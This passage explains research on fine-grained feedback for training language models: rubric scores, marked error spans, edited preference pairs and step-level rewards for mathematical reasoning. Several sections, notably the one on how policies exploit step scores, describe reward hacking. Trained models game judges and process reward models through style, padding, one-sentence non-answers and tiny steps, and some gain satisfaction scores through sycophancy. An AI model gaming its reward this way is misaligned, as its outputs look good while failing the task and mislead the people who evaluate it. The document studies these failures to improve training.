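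A judge's general biases can also affect many criteria at once. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as the sum of true quality, random noise, and a joint bias that covers things like verbosity and sycophancy. If training raises the bias term, the rubric score rises even if the response is no better. Splitting the judgment into 20 criteria offers little protection if the same bias influences all 20.

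### The attribution ratio

Separate scores can also help select better pairs for ordinary preference training. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, introduced an "attribution ratio" meant to keep only pairs that differ mainly in an intended quality. They start with a criterion, such as citing primary sources, and generate prompts where it should matter, with 20 responses to each. An AI judge scores every response from 1 to 10 on the criterion, and scores its overall quality in a separate query that doesn't mention the criterion.

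They first discard prompts where the criterion seems irrelevant, which they identify by checking whether responses that meet it also have higher overall scores. For each remaining pair, let $\Delta_A$ be the difference in the criterion score and $\Delta_B$ the difference in the overall score. The ratio is

$$\text{AR} = \frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A,\,\Delta_B)}$$

The method drops pairs with a ratio below 0.6 and pairs where the preferred response isn't better on both scores. It ranks the rest by the ratio times $\Delta_B$, which equals the smaller of the two differences.

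| Difference on the criterion | Difference overall | Ratio | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.4 | dropped |

The dropped pair has a large difference in quality that the criterion probably doesn't explain. But the pair with a ratio of 0.75 ranks above the one with a ratio of 1, so the ranking favours pairs with large differences on both scores over pairs that isolate the criterion.

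A ratio of 1 means only that the criterion difference is at least as large as the overall difference, which doesn't establish that the criterion caused the judge's preference. Suppose one response cites far more sources than another and is also much warmer, and the judge prefers it only for its warmth. If their citation scores differ by 5 and their overall scores by 4, the ratio is 1 and the method keeps the pair. A halo effect would make this worse, because a judge who likes a response may also score it higher on the criterion, which raises the ratio. To show that the citations caused the preference, the researchers would have to add or remove them and leave the rest of the response alone.

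The selected pairs do seem to train models well. On a test of following instructions, a model scored 35.0% after training on 20,000 of them, 32.3% after training on 35,000 pairs with human preferences, and 25.7% before either training. When the researchers removed the attribution ratio from the method, the score fell to 31.3%. They ran each training only once, so some of these differences could be chance. The results support using the ratio to select training data, but it could work for that purpose without correctly measuring why one response is better.

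### Choosing the list and the weights

With whole-response ratings, a developer may never find out how much accuracy counts relative to warmth. A rubric states the weight of each criterion, so a doctor could object if formatting counted as much as a warning about a dangerous dose. The developer can then change the weight and retrain the model without collecting new ratings.

Somebody still has to write the list of criteria, and in the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, its contents mattered more than the weights. A generic list, with criteria such as being concise and containing correct information, worked worse than lists written for each prompt. Using only the essential criteria lowered the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 34.9%, but removing the labels that marked some criteria as more important didn't lower it (38.8%). Weights may matter little on average but still decide the cases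 where criteria conflict, as in the sugar example.

Rubrics written by people did about as well as those a language model wrote from reference answers (34.8% against 35.9%), so writing them needn't be expensive. But a rubric written from a reference answer leaves out whatever that answer leaves out, and training doesn't reward a response for a quality that no criterion mentions. If a rubric covered only advice, the gentle reply to a user panicking about a presentation would get no credit for its tone.

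Whole-response ratings can capture such qualities, so they are still a useful check on a list. If a model's rubric score rises during training but people who haven't seen the rubric like the model's answers less, the rubric is probably missing something or the judge is making mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues made this kind of comparison with AI judges in place of people. It showed that the trained model had become worse overall, but they needed separate scores to see that it had become less concise and less accurate. A low accuracy score still doesn't show which sentence is wrong.

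## Marking the good and bad passages of a response

Raters can show which sentence is wrong by marking it. In the warm answer about sugar, a rater might mark the sentence that blames sugar as false and the suggestion to swap the cake for fruit as useless, and leave the sympathy unmarked. A developer can then train a reward model to predict such marks, or have a language model rewrite the bad passages and train on the original and rewritten versions.

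### Three kinds of error

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) took the first approach in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They used ambiguous factual questions, each with Wikipedia passages that help answer it. A small language model wrote the answers, and 15 crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test marked the errors in about 3,350 of them. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each of three kinds of error.

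| Error | When the policy gets the reward | Reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | after each clause | +1 or −1 | 0.3 |
| Wrong or unverifiable facts | after each sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.5 |
| Missing information | at the end of the response | a score | 0.3 |

A "clause" here is any stretch of a sentence between commas or semicolons. The first two reward models give +1 if they detect no error and −1 if they detect one. The third learned from pairs of answers in which one left out less of the necessary information. Apart from the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the rewards for a response add up to

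$$R = 0.3\sum_i c_i + 0.5\sum_j f_j + 0.3\,m$$

where $c_i$ is the reward for clause $i$, $f_j$ is the reward for sentence $j$, and $m$ is the score for completeness. The weights work much as they do for separate scores, but the policy gets most of the rewards partway through the response. A false sentence about sugar would cost it 0.5 at the end of that sentence, and the useful suggestions after it would still earn their own rewards.

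For comparison, the same crowdworkers compared whole answers, and the researchers trained another copy of the model on those choices. People then judged both models on 200 new questions. The model trained on marks made fewer factual errors. Its answers were more complete on 19.5% of the questions and less complete on 9.5%, with ties on the rest. Training on whole-response choices also reduced factual errors, but it made the answers more irrelevant or repetitive than they were before training.

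On overall quality, people preferred the model trained on marks for 61 questions (30.5%) and the other model for 49 (24.5%), and called the remaining 45% ties. The gap could easily be chance, but the result is still notable because the other model was trained on overall quality.

The two models differed in more than the location of the rewards. The whole-response reward model was also poor at its job, picking the preferred answer in only 57.2% of new pairs, while the completeness model was right in 70.9% of its own pairs. A separate experiment by Wu and colleagues comes closer to isolating location. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to avoid toxic language, using an automatic toxicity detector for the reward. One version got a single reward at the end. The other got a reward after each sentence, equal to the fall in toxicity that the sentence caused:

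$$\text{reward}_j = T(\text{first } j-1 \text{ sentences}) - T(\text{first } j \text{ sentences})$$

When these rewards are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the starting toxicity minus the final toxicity. Both versions therefore reward the same thing overall and differ only in when the reward arrives. On a scale from 0 to 1, toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with a reward for each sentence. Knowing where the toxicity was seems to have helped, at least for a single attribute that a program can measure in unfinished text.

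### Changing the weights

Like separate scores, marks don't determine how much an irrelevant clause should count relative to a false sentence. Wu and colleagues chose weights that let all three rewards rise during training, then tried others. The table shows the results of changing only the weight on relevance. The two error rates come from the reward models themselves.

| Weight on relevance | Clauses without a relevance error | Sentences without a factual error | Length compared with the middle row |
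|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 64% | 76% | 24% shorter |
| 0.3 | 51% | 82% | – |
| 0.2 | 42% | 86% | 11% longer |

A higher weight on relevance made the answers shorter and less accurate. Wu and colleagues suggest that the relevance reward discourages background information from the passages, which is usually accurate. The reward formula is consistent with this explanation. A true but irrelevant sentence with two clauses gains 0.5 for its facts and loses twice the relevance weight. Its net reward is therefore −0.3 at the highest weight, −0.1 at the middle one and 0.1 at the lowest, so padding an answer with such sentences increases the reward only at the lowest weight.

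Removing a reward had larger effects. Without the relevance reward, answers became 76% longer as the model copied from the passages. Without the factual reward, its answers were short and contained made-up information. A developer can therefore use the weights to choose between terse and thorough answers.

### Rewriting one passage at a time

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) used annotators' marks to create new pairs of answers. Four annotators read pairs of long answers by Llama 3.1 8B to demanding questions about reviews, news stories, encyclopedia articles and research papers. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, such as "it's too wordy" or "it states something that's factually wrong", and then chose the better answer.

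The same model then revised each answer one disliked passage at a time, from beginning to end. If an annotator had marked the sentence about sugar and the suggestion about fruit, the first revision would correct the sentence, and the second would keep that correction and replace the suggestion. Each version and the next form a training pair, with the later version treated as the better one.

Such pairs reduce confounding because whatever the two versions share cancels out. If a revision leaves the answer's warmth, length and layout alone, training on the pair doesn't push the model to change them. When a rater chooses between the warm and curt answers, the two differ in all these ways at once.

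The cancellation also happens in DPO, which scores a response by adding up how much more likely each token has become. Tokens before the edit have the same context in both versions, so their contributions cancel exactly. Tokens after the edit follow slightly different text, so theirs cancel only approximately. Most of the training signal therefore falls on the edited passage and the text after it.

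Editing a response directly creates a pair that differs mainly in one quality. Wang and colleagues instead used their attribution ratio to search for such pairs among responses that also differed in other ways.

Editing one passage can change more than one attribute, though. Correcting the sentence about sugar makes the answer more accurate and also less agreeable to the parent, so we can't tell from the pair alone which change the annotator wanted. The ticked reason can help, if the annotator knows their reason and reports it correctly. But annotators ticked an average of 3.8 reasons per passage, so many edits probably changed several attributes. The model could also alter nearby text to keep the answer coherent.

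Separate evidence suggests that small revisions make better training data than unrelated answers. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo minimally improve a smaller model's answers, then paired each revision with its original. For a control dataset, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the winning answers from scratch. They trained the smaller model on each dataset with a variant of DPO that explicitly raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. On a set of hard questions, training on the revisions improved the model's score by up to 7.65 points, while the best version trained on the control data scored 1.7 points lower than before training.

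The advantage depended on the training method. With ordinary DPO, the revisions improved the score by at most 0.55 points, compared with 4 points for pairs where GPT-4 Turbo had chosen between two of the model's own answers. DPO trains the model only to widen the gap between winner and loser, so it can make both less likely. CH-Wang and colleagues also found that DPO could fail badly on pairs that differed by one edit, and used another variant.

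### Cost and results

Marking took little extra time. Annotators spent 455 seconds on a pair of answers when they gave marks, reasons and a choice, 9% longer than the 419 seconds they spent when they gave only a choice. In both cases they had to read a difficult question and two long answers. In the extra 36 seconds, they marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per answer, each of which could become a training pair. Wu and colleagues also found the time needed for marking reasonable. A crowdworker could mark and correct one answer in about six minutes, the same time it took to compare four answers with each other.

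To test the result, CH-Wang and colleagues trained copies of the model on different kinds of pairs and had four people compare the copies' answers to 40 new prompts.

| Training pairs | Elo score from human judges |
|---|---|
| Plain choices between two answers | 1465 |
| Original answer and its first edit | 1525 |
| Original answer and full rewrite | 1612 |
| One edit at a time (277 pairs) | 1620 |
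| One edit at a time (all 1,303 pairs) | 1634 |

The gap between 1634 and 1465 means the model trained on edits should win about 73% of comparisons with the one trained on plain choices. The 95% interval for that gap runs from 4 to 247 points, so the true win rate could be from 51% to 81%. An AI judge, which made many more comparisons, found a larger gap of 253 points, with less uncertainty.

The marks covered only 277 responses, and nobody knows whether the method would improve a much stronger model. Nobody checked that each edit improved the response, and a half-revised answer might be worse than the original if its tone or argument is no longer consistent.

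The table also gives little evidence that revisions help because they change one passage at a time. A full rewrite changes every disliked passage at once, and training on full rewrites did almost as well as training on the same number of single edits (1612 against 1620). Both beat training on plain choices by a much larger margin. Most of the benefit may therefore come from fixing what a person disliked, and separating the fixes may add little. More data might still reveal an advantage for single edits, since the intervals are wide enough to hide one.

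### Why raters agree on errors but not on passages

The two studies seem to disagree about how reliable marks are. Wu and colleagues report higher agreement on marked errors than on choices between whole answers, though they give no figure for the choices. CH-Wang and colleagues found moderate agreement on choices and almost none on exactly which passages to mark.

Wu and colleagues' crowdworkers looked for defined errors and could check the facts against the supplied passages, so there was usually a right answer. CH-Wang and colleagues instead asked people what they liked and disliked, and didn't tell them how many passages of the response to mark. If one annotator marked only the sentence about sugar and another only the suggestion about fruit, their marks wouldn't overlap, even though each might accept the other's complaint.

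The studies also measured agreement differently. Wu and colleagues found that exact boundaries rarely matched in their data too, so they asked instead whether two people had found an error in the same clause or sentence. The two agreed on 83% of clauses for relevance and 92% of sentences for facts, and on whether the answer was complete in 85% of cases. These percentages include agreement by chance, which the statistic kappa removes:

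$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

About 75% of the answers were incomplete, so two raters labelling answers at random in that proportion would agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Agreement of 85% then gives a kappa of 0.6. CH-Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.47 for choices between answers, which corresponds to about 74% agreement if each side wins half the time, close to the 73% among InstructGPT's contractors. Raters therefore agreed somewhat more on a defined error than on an overall choice, but the difference is smaller than the 85% figure suggests.

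People given clear definitions may still mark different text. Professional translators who check translations use detailed lists of error types, but *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) found that their marks matched at only 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when marks that shared a single character counted as a match. For awkward phrasing, which is a matter of taste, agreement was 0.19. *MisSpans* (2026), a study of false passages in fake news, found much higher agreement when marks didn't have to match exactly.

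Much of this disagreement comes from people missing errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators revise a colleague's error marks. The translators kept 62–67% of the marks unchanged, deleted 21–25%, and added new ones equal to 55–59% of the original number. Even when reviewing their own work, they added 30–41%. Seeing a mark may also have persuaded some translators to accept it. When the researchers added false error marks, the translators left 13% of them unchanged in one language pair and 25% in the other.

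An unmarked passage is therefore weak evidence that the rater approved of it. This matters more for Wu and colleagues' method, which treats every unmarked clause as free of relevance errors, than for CH-Wang and colleagues' method, which builds pairs only from passages that somebody disliked. Labels for the steps of a mathematical solution avoid part of the problem, because the rater judges steps that are already separated.

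### When finer feedback doesn't help

More detailed feedback can also describe the wrong things. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) studied this using about 5,000 AI-generated images. Nine people had rated their satisfaction with each image. The researchers trained one reward model directly on the average ratings. Another first predicted up to 12 separate scores, for qualities such as brightness or whether the image contained the right objects, then combined them to predict the same ratings. The direct model predicted people's ratings of new images better.

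The detailed scores came from other AI models and may not match what people saw in the images. The second reward model could only combine these scores as a weighted sum, which may have been too simple. The list may also have left out what people cared about. When people compared images that the two reward models had picked, they preferred each model's choices about equally often (25.6% and 24.9%) and were unsure about the rest, so the direct model's advantage may not matter much in practice.

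Collins and colleagues tested the effect of the list of attributes by inventing a rater who judged images only on whether they were photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. The detailed model beat the direct one when it had scores for those three attributes. Adding irrelevant attributes made little difference, but using only irrelevant ones made the predictions much worse. *Beyond Binary Preference* (2026) found a clearer benefit in training an image generator, where a reward with seven dimensions did better than two coarser versions on every measure.

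These studies scored attributes of whole images, but a list of error types for marking text, like a rubric, can leave out what raters care about. CH-Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by drawing their list of reasons from a pilot study, in which people explained their marks in their own words, and by including an "other" option. Asking for more detail can also waste raters' effort. People in Collins and colleagues' study took 56 seconds to judge which of two images was more distorted and 53 seconds to say which they preferred overall.

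### Faults that belong to the whole response

Raters can't highlight information that a response leaves out. If an answer about the party never mentions noise and excitement as a likely cause of the child's behaviour, every sentence in it may still be fine. Three-quarters of the answers in Wu and colleagues' data left out information that the source passages contained, so they scored completeness once for the whole response and asked crowdworkers to mark the missing information in the passages instead. Translators also have a source text to compare against, but they still struggle to mark omissions consistently. Almaghout and colleagues found agreement of only 0.20 on missing content in one large dataset, against 0.45 for marked errors in general.

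Balance is hard to mark for a similar reason. An answer might give nine suggestions about diet and one about rest, each harmless by itself. CH-Wang and colleagues let annotators tick "too one-sided" as a reason for disliking a passage, and also asked what they disliked about each response as a whole. But the responses were revised one disliked passage at a time, so a complaint about the whole answer didn't produce a training pair of its own.

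Marks also reveal more about what people dislike than about what they like, and a response with no disliked passages could still be dull. Annotators marked nine times as many disliked passages as liked ones, and there was no reason for the model to rewrite the liked ones.

Asking for an overall rating as well can recover some of this. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), people marked the errors in translations and their severity, but not their type, and then scored the whole translation. This was 32% faster than the standard method with error types and produced higher agreement. Scores calculated from the marks alone were worse than those that also used the overall rating, so the overall ratings contained information that was not in the marks.

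## Grading each step of a mathematical solution

People often disagree when they mark the passages they like or dislike, and there may be no way to settle who is right. Mathematics offers a cleaner test because a step in a solution is right or wrong whether or not anyone likes how it is written, and a program can usually check the final answer.

Outcome supervision is feedback on the final result only, and process supervision is feedback on each step that leads to it. Suppose a parent buys 4 packs of 6 juice boxes for a party and the children drink 10. A model works out how many are left:

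1. 4 × 6 = 26, so there were 26 boxes.
2. 26 − 10 = 14, so 14 are left.

The first result is 2 too high and the subtraction then comes out 2 too low, so the errors cancel and the final answer of 14 is correct. Outcome supervision counts this solution as a success, and training on it makes both mistakes more likely. Process supervision marks the first step as wrong.

### Right answers with wrong steps

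*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often human annotators found a wrong step in solutions with the right answer.

One version of the 70-billion-parameter model learned from final answers by repeatedly writing many solutions and training on those that reached the correct answer. Another learned to imitate the human-written solutions in the dataset. In the test, each version wrote 96 solutions per problem, and a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. The outcome reward model had learned from final answers, and the process reward model from annotators' labels for each step.

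| Training | Method of choosing | Wrong final answer | Wrong step despite right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then step rewards | process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

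With the same method of choosing an answer, training on final answers and training on steps differed by less than 2 points in final-answer error. That is a good result for outcome supervision, because a final answer is at most four tokens long and a full solution is hundreds. But the models trained on final answers made many more mistakes on the way to a right answer. The best of them had a wrong step in 12.4% of the solutions that reached the right answer, compared with 3.8% for the version that received feedback on steps throughout.

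The size of that gap is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. Two people checked each solution, and the percentages are averages of their results. In the 12.4% case, at least one annotator found a wrong step in 22.8% of solutions, but both did in only 2.1%. In the 3.8% case, the figures were 7.1% and 0.5%. With about 200 solutions per model, both annotators found a wrong step in about four solutions in the first case and about one in the second.

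One solution suggests why raters might disagree. The problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days. The model correctly works out that he uses 6 a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies 6 by 2 to get 12. Although the sentence is nonsense, the calculation is right, so one person could call the step wrong and another could call it right but badly worded.

### What a reward model can learn from final answers

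The most surprising result is that the outcome reward model's predictions agreed more often with human labels of individual steps than with the kind of labels it was trained on. The model makes a prediction after every step, and its training label for every step is whether the solution's final answer was right. If a solution begins with three correct steps and then reaches a wrong answer, all of its steps are labeled "incorrect". Uesato and colleagues compared the model's predictions with human labels for 913 steps and found that they agreed 85% of the time, compared with 77% for final-answer labels.

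Averaging can explain part of this. Suppose a correct first step leads to the right answer 70% of the time and a wrong first step does so 5% of the time. The best predictions a reward model can make after the first step are then 70% and 5%. Rounded to "correct" and "incorrect", these predictions always match the human label for the step. But 30% of solutions with a correct first step go wrong later, and for those the rounded prediction doesn't match the final-answer label. The reward model can still learn whether the first step is correct because the effects of later steps average out over many solutions.

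That can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers found a similar result for the last step alone, when no later step can go wrong. They suspect that recognizing a bad step is easier for the model than working out the answer. The table is consistent with this. When the outcome reward model replaced the majority vote, wrong steps among right answers fell from 11.4% to 4.4%, which would be hard to explain if the reward model judged only the answers.

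A policy can also learn sound reasoning from final answers alone, under a condition that Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, make explicit. Let $p$ be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that sound reasoning reaches the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that flawed reasoning does. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is $p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$. Compared with that average, the two kinds of solution earn

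$$\text{sound: } (1-p)(\alpha-\beta), \qquad \text{flawed: } -p(\alpha-\beta)$$

Training makes solutions more common if they earn more reward than average, so sound reasoning becomes more common as long as $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. Sycophancy becomes more common in the same way when it correlates with reward.

This result holds for flawed reasoning on average, but some kinds can still spread. If half the solutions are sound, with $\alpha$ at 0.9 and $\beta$ at 0.3, the average reward is 0.6. A habit of skipping the hard step and guessing a likely answer will become more common if it works 80% of the time, because its reward is then above average.

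In mathematics, $\alpha$ is usually much larger than $\beta$, because a mistake seldom leads to the right number. Uesato and colleagues warn that, for this reason, their result may not hold in other domains. If the outcome is a user's satisfaction, for example, a response may improve it by manipulating the user or by agreeing with the user's mistake, as the warm answer about sugar does.

### Labels for 800,000 steps

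Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI repeated the comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step* with harder problems, a stronger model based on GPT-4, and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels, compared with about 10,000 for Uesato and colleagues. It covers 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. A neutral step could be technically valid but a poor suggestion, so the labels reflect some judgment of whether a step is good, as well as whether it is correct. To qualify, labellers had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on a screening test.

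The labellers stopped at the first step they rated negative. For a fully correct solution, process supervision therefore gives the same information as outcome supervision, since both imply that every step is right. For a failed solution, it adds only the location of the first mistake. Stopping there keeps the comparison between the two methods simple. It also saves work, because labellers don't have to decide what counts as correct in a calculation that already depends on a wrong number.

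On hard problems, learning where the first mistake is can be much more informative than learning that the solution is wrong. Suppose 95% of a model's solutions to a problem are wrong. Learning that a particular solution is wrong provides only 0.07 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If the first mistake is equally likely to be in any of ten steps, learning which one adds 3.3 bits. Lightman and colleagues believe process supervision did so well because it makes credit assignment easier, meaning working out which steps deserve the credit or blame.

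In the test, each reward model chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. The process reward model scored a solution by multiplying together its estimated probabilities that each step was correct.

| Method of choosing | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Process reward model | 78.2% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% |
| Majority vote | 69.6% |

The process reward model also did best on more than 200 recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, scoring 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model.

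These numbers don't isolate the effect of step labels, because the two reward models trained on different solutions. The outcome model trained on about ten times as many. The process model trained mostly on wrong solutions that an earlier reward model had rated highly, and a separate experiment suggested that choosing solutions this way makes each label about 2.6 times as useful.

The researchers therefore ran a smaller comparison, training three sets of small reward models on identical solutions. Human labels would have cost too much, so the large process reward model supplied labels instead. One set learned from its judgment of each step, another from its judgment of each whole solution, and the third from a check of the final answer. Step labels worked best however many solutions the models trained on. The large model's whole-solution judgments also worked better than the final-answer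 check, which wrongly credits solutions like the one about juice boxes. Outcome supervision here therefore accepts some flawed solutions and, separately, doesn't locate the mistakes in the ones it rejects.

This result and the one from 2022 can both be right. In the smaller comparison, a few step labels did about as well as many final answers, and step labels pulled ahead as their number grew. Uesato and colleagues may have had too few step labels to see the difference. They also used easier problems, where models fail less often and knowing the location of a mistake helps less. Neither study shows what happens when a policy is heavily optimized against a process reward model. Lightman and colleagues used theirs only to choose among finished solutions.

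### Flawed reasoning after training on final answers

Despite these results, developers mostly went on to use outcome supervision. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on automatically checkable answers as the standard way to teach models to reason, though this method is limited to tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming. A program can check millions of answers with almost no human effort, while people have to read every step they label.

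Flawed reasoning remains common in models of this kind. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang et al., 2025) used a language model as a judge to look for invalid steps in solutions with correct answers. The judge found such steps in 20–40% of these solutions from three models of different sizes. Typical faults were guessing the answer or skipping a necessary part of the argument. The judge was fairly reliable. On a benchmark of correct answers with known flaws, it caught 91% of the flawed solutions, and 85% of those it flagged were flawed.

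When a small model was trained on final answers, its accuracy rose, but the share of its correct solutions with flawed reasoning stayed near 30%. This is compatible with Wen and colleagues' finding that such training makes sound reasoning more common. If accuracy rises from 40% to 80% and the flawed share stays at 30%, fully sound solutions rise from 28% to 56% of all solutions, and correct answers with flawed reasoning also double, from 12% to 24%.

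Ding and colleagues then penalized the flawed solutions. A sound solution earned 1, a flawed solution with the right answer 0, and a solution with the wrong answer −1. The training algorithm compares each solution's score with the average for the same problem, so the effect of a 0 changes over time. When 10% of solutions are sound, 20% are flawed and 70% are wrong, the average is −0.6. A score of 0 is above that, so flawed solutions become more common. When the shares are 50%, 20% and 30%, the average is 0.2, and flawed solutions become less common because they score below it. This suited the researchers, who had found that flawed solutions help a weak model make progress early in training.

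The table shows the results for a model with 32 billion parameters. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Test | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Flawed share without penalty | Flawed share with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
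| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

The penalty improved both the reasoning and the answers. The researchers tried three penalty sizes on a smaller model, and the largest worked best. People who checked 20 correct solutions per test found the same pattern as the AI judge, though the samples are tiny. On AIME 2024, for example, flawed solutions fell from four to two.

The results on GPQA-Diamond, the multiple-choice test, support the warning about domains other than mathematics. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, but it would almost never guess an AIME answer, which is a whole number from 0 to 999. A correct answer is weaker evidence of sound steps when bad reasoning can more easily produce it. Nearly half of the solutions with correct answers on GPQA-Diamond were flawed, and the penalty changed that only slightly.

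### How policies exploit step scores

Training on final answers can leave much flawed reasoning in place, but training the policy on step scores instead can produce high scores with few correct answers. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a small model, difficult AIME problems, and two public process reward models. With one reward model, the policy's score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while its accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the other, the score reached a perfect 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero.

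The high scores show that the reward models accepted bad solutions. The low accuracy alone is weak evidence against them, since the policy was probably too weak to solve many of these problems under any reward. To find out what the first policy had learned, the researchers had another model rephrase its solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 in training, and it fell to 0.472 after the rephrasing, so about 43% of the gain came from style. Rephrasing barely changed the scores of ordinary solutions, so the drop isn't a general effect of rewording. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, similarly warns that rewarding plausible steps can teach a policy to sound correct while it becomes less reliable.

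How the policy cheats depends partly on how the developer turns step scores into a reward.

| Reward | What the policy learned to do |
|---|---|
| Predicted chance of success after the last step | write elaborate, wrong solutions |
| Lowest score of any step | write one harmless sentence and stop |
| Share of steps before the first mistake | skip steps it was unsure about |
| Credit for everything before the first mistake | split its work into many small steps |
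| Whether a source text supports each sentence | add true sentences that contribute nothing |

Tiwari and colleagues observed the first two. The harmless sentence announced that the model would solve the problem step by step, and it had no mistakes because it included no mathematics. Ding and colleagues report the third, and *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the fourth. The last comes from *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), which applied step rewards to questions about supplied texts and had to add a penalty for sentences that repeated earlier ones.

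Fluent mistakes can deceive a process reward model even when the policy isn't padding. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, describe a problem that asks for the largest possible value of

$$\frac{wx+xy+yz}{w^2+x^2+y^2+z^2}$$

for positive numbers. The model assumed that all four were equal, which gives 3/4. The true maximum is $(1+\sqrt5)/4$, or about 0.81. Every step after the assumption followed neatly, and the solution's step scores combined to 0.736, well above the average of 0.643 for other wrong solutions to the problem.

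Rewarding each correct step can give a failed solution a higher score than a successful one. Suppose each correct step adds 0.2 and a right answer adds 1. A solution with three correct steps and the right answer scores 1.6, while one with nine correct steps before a fatal mistake scores 1.8. Training on these scores would then push the policy toward long solutions, whether or not they succeed.

More accurate step checks don't remove every side effect. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a very small model on GSM8K and rewarded it for the share of its steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution. It reached 63.7% accuracy, compared with 53.8% when the reward depended only on the final answer. But its solutions were much longer than necessary, and in a sample of 45 questions only about 10 had logically valid reasoning, compared with about 18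 for the model trained on final answers. Giving the final answer a tenth of the weight in the reward raised the number of valid solutions to 27 and lowered accuracy by less than 3 points. The sample is small, but it shows that a solution can contain many correct calculations and still not make sense as an argument.

### Combining step scores with final answers

Several methods from 2026 use step scores mainly where the final answer provides no guidance. The usual algorithm learns by comparing several solutions to the same problem, so it learns nothing from the reward when all of them are wrong. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, found that this happened for 46% of the problems in MATH with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Their method uses step scores in those cases and only the final answers otherwise.

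| Reward for the small model | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 71.1% | 39.8% |
| Product of step scores only | 31.2% | 14.2% |
| Product of step scores when every answer is wrong | 71.0% | 39.6% |
| VeriGate | 72.1% | 41.6% |

Replacing the answer check with step scores greatly reduced this model's performance but barely affected a larger model's. Using the same crude step scores only in hopeless cases recovered nearly all of the loss. VeriGate's more careful way of assigning credit added a point or two, so on these two tests it mattered much less than restricting when step scores were used.

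Agrawal and colleagues also scored the models' solutions with a second process reward model. Solutions from the model trained on step scores alone averaged 0.51 on the scorer used in training and 0.03 on the other. VeriGate's solutions averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Both models were right less than 2% of the time on the difficult problems in this test, so VeriGate's higher score on the second scorer is weak evidence of better reasoning. But the drop from 0.51 to 0.03 suggests that the model trained on step scores alone had mostly learned the quirks of one scorer.

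Liu and colleagues use the process reward model only to find the first mistake in a failed solution. They found that 88% of failed solutions began with at least one correct step, and that the correct beginning averaged 34% of the steps. Training on final answers discourages these correct steps along with the mistake. If a successful solution starts the same way, the policy receives opposite signals about the same steps.

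The method gives the correct steps before the first mistake half the reward of a fully successful solution. It withholds this credit from the last stretch before the mistake, where most of the extra steps appeared, to stop the model from splitting its work into tiny steps. Averaged over eight mathematics tests, the method raised the accuracy of three small models by 1.4 to 1.9 points compared with rewarding only final answers. An older method, which mixes the average step score into the reward, did worse than rewarding only final answers for all three models.

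The researchers also tried to show that the correct beginnings of failed solutions are valuable. On 8 of 30 competition problems, the model failed 32 times but found the answer when it continued from the correct beginning of a failed attempt. However, it had 32 tries from each beginning, or up to about a thousand per problem, so some of these successes could have come from the extra tries.

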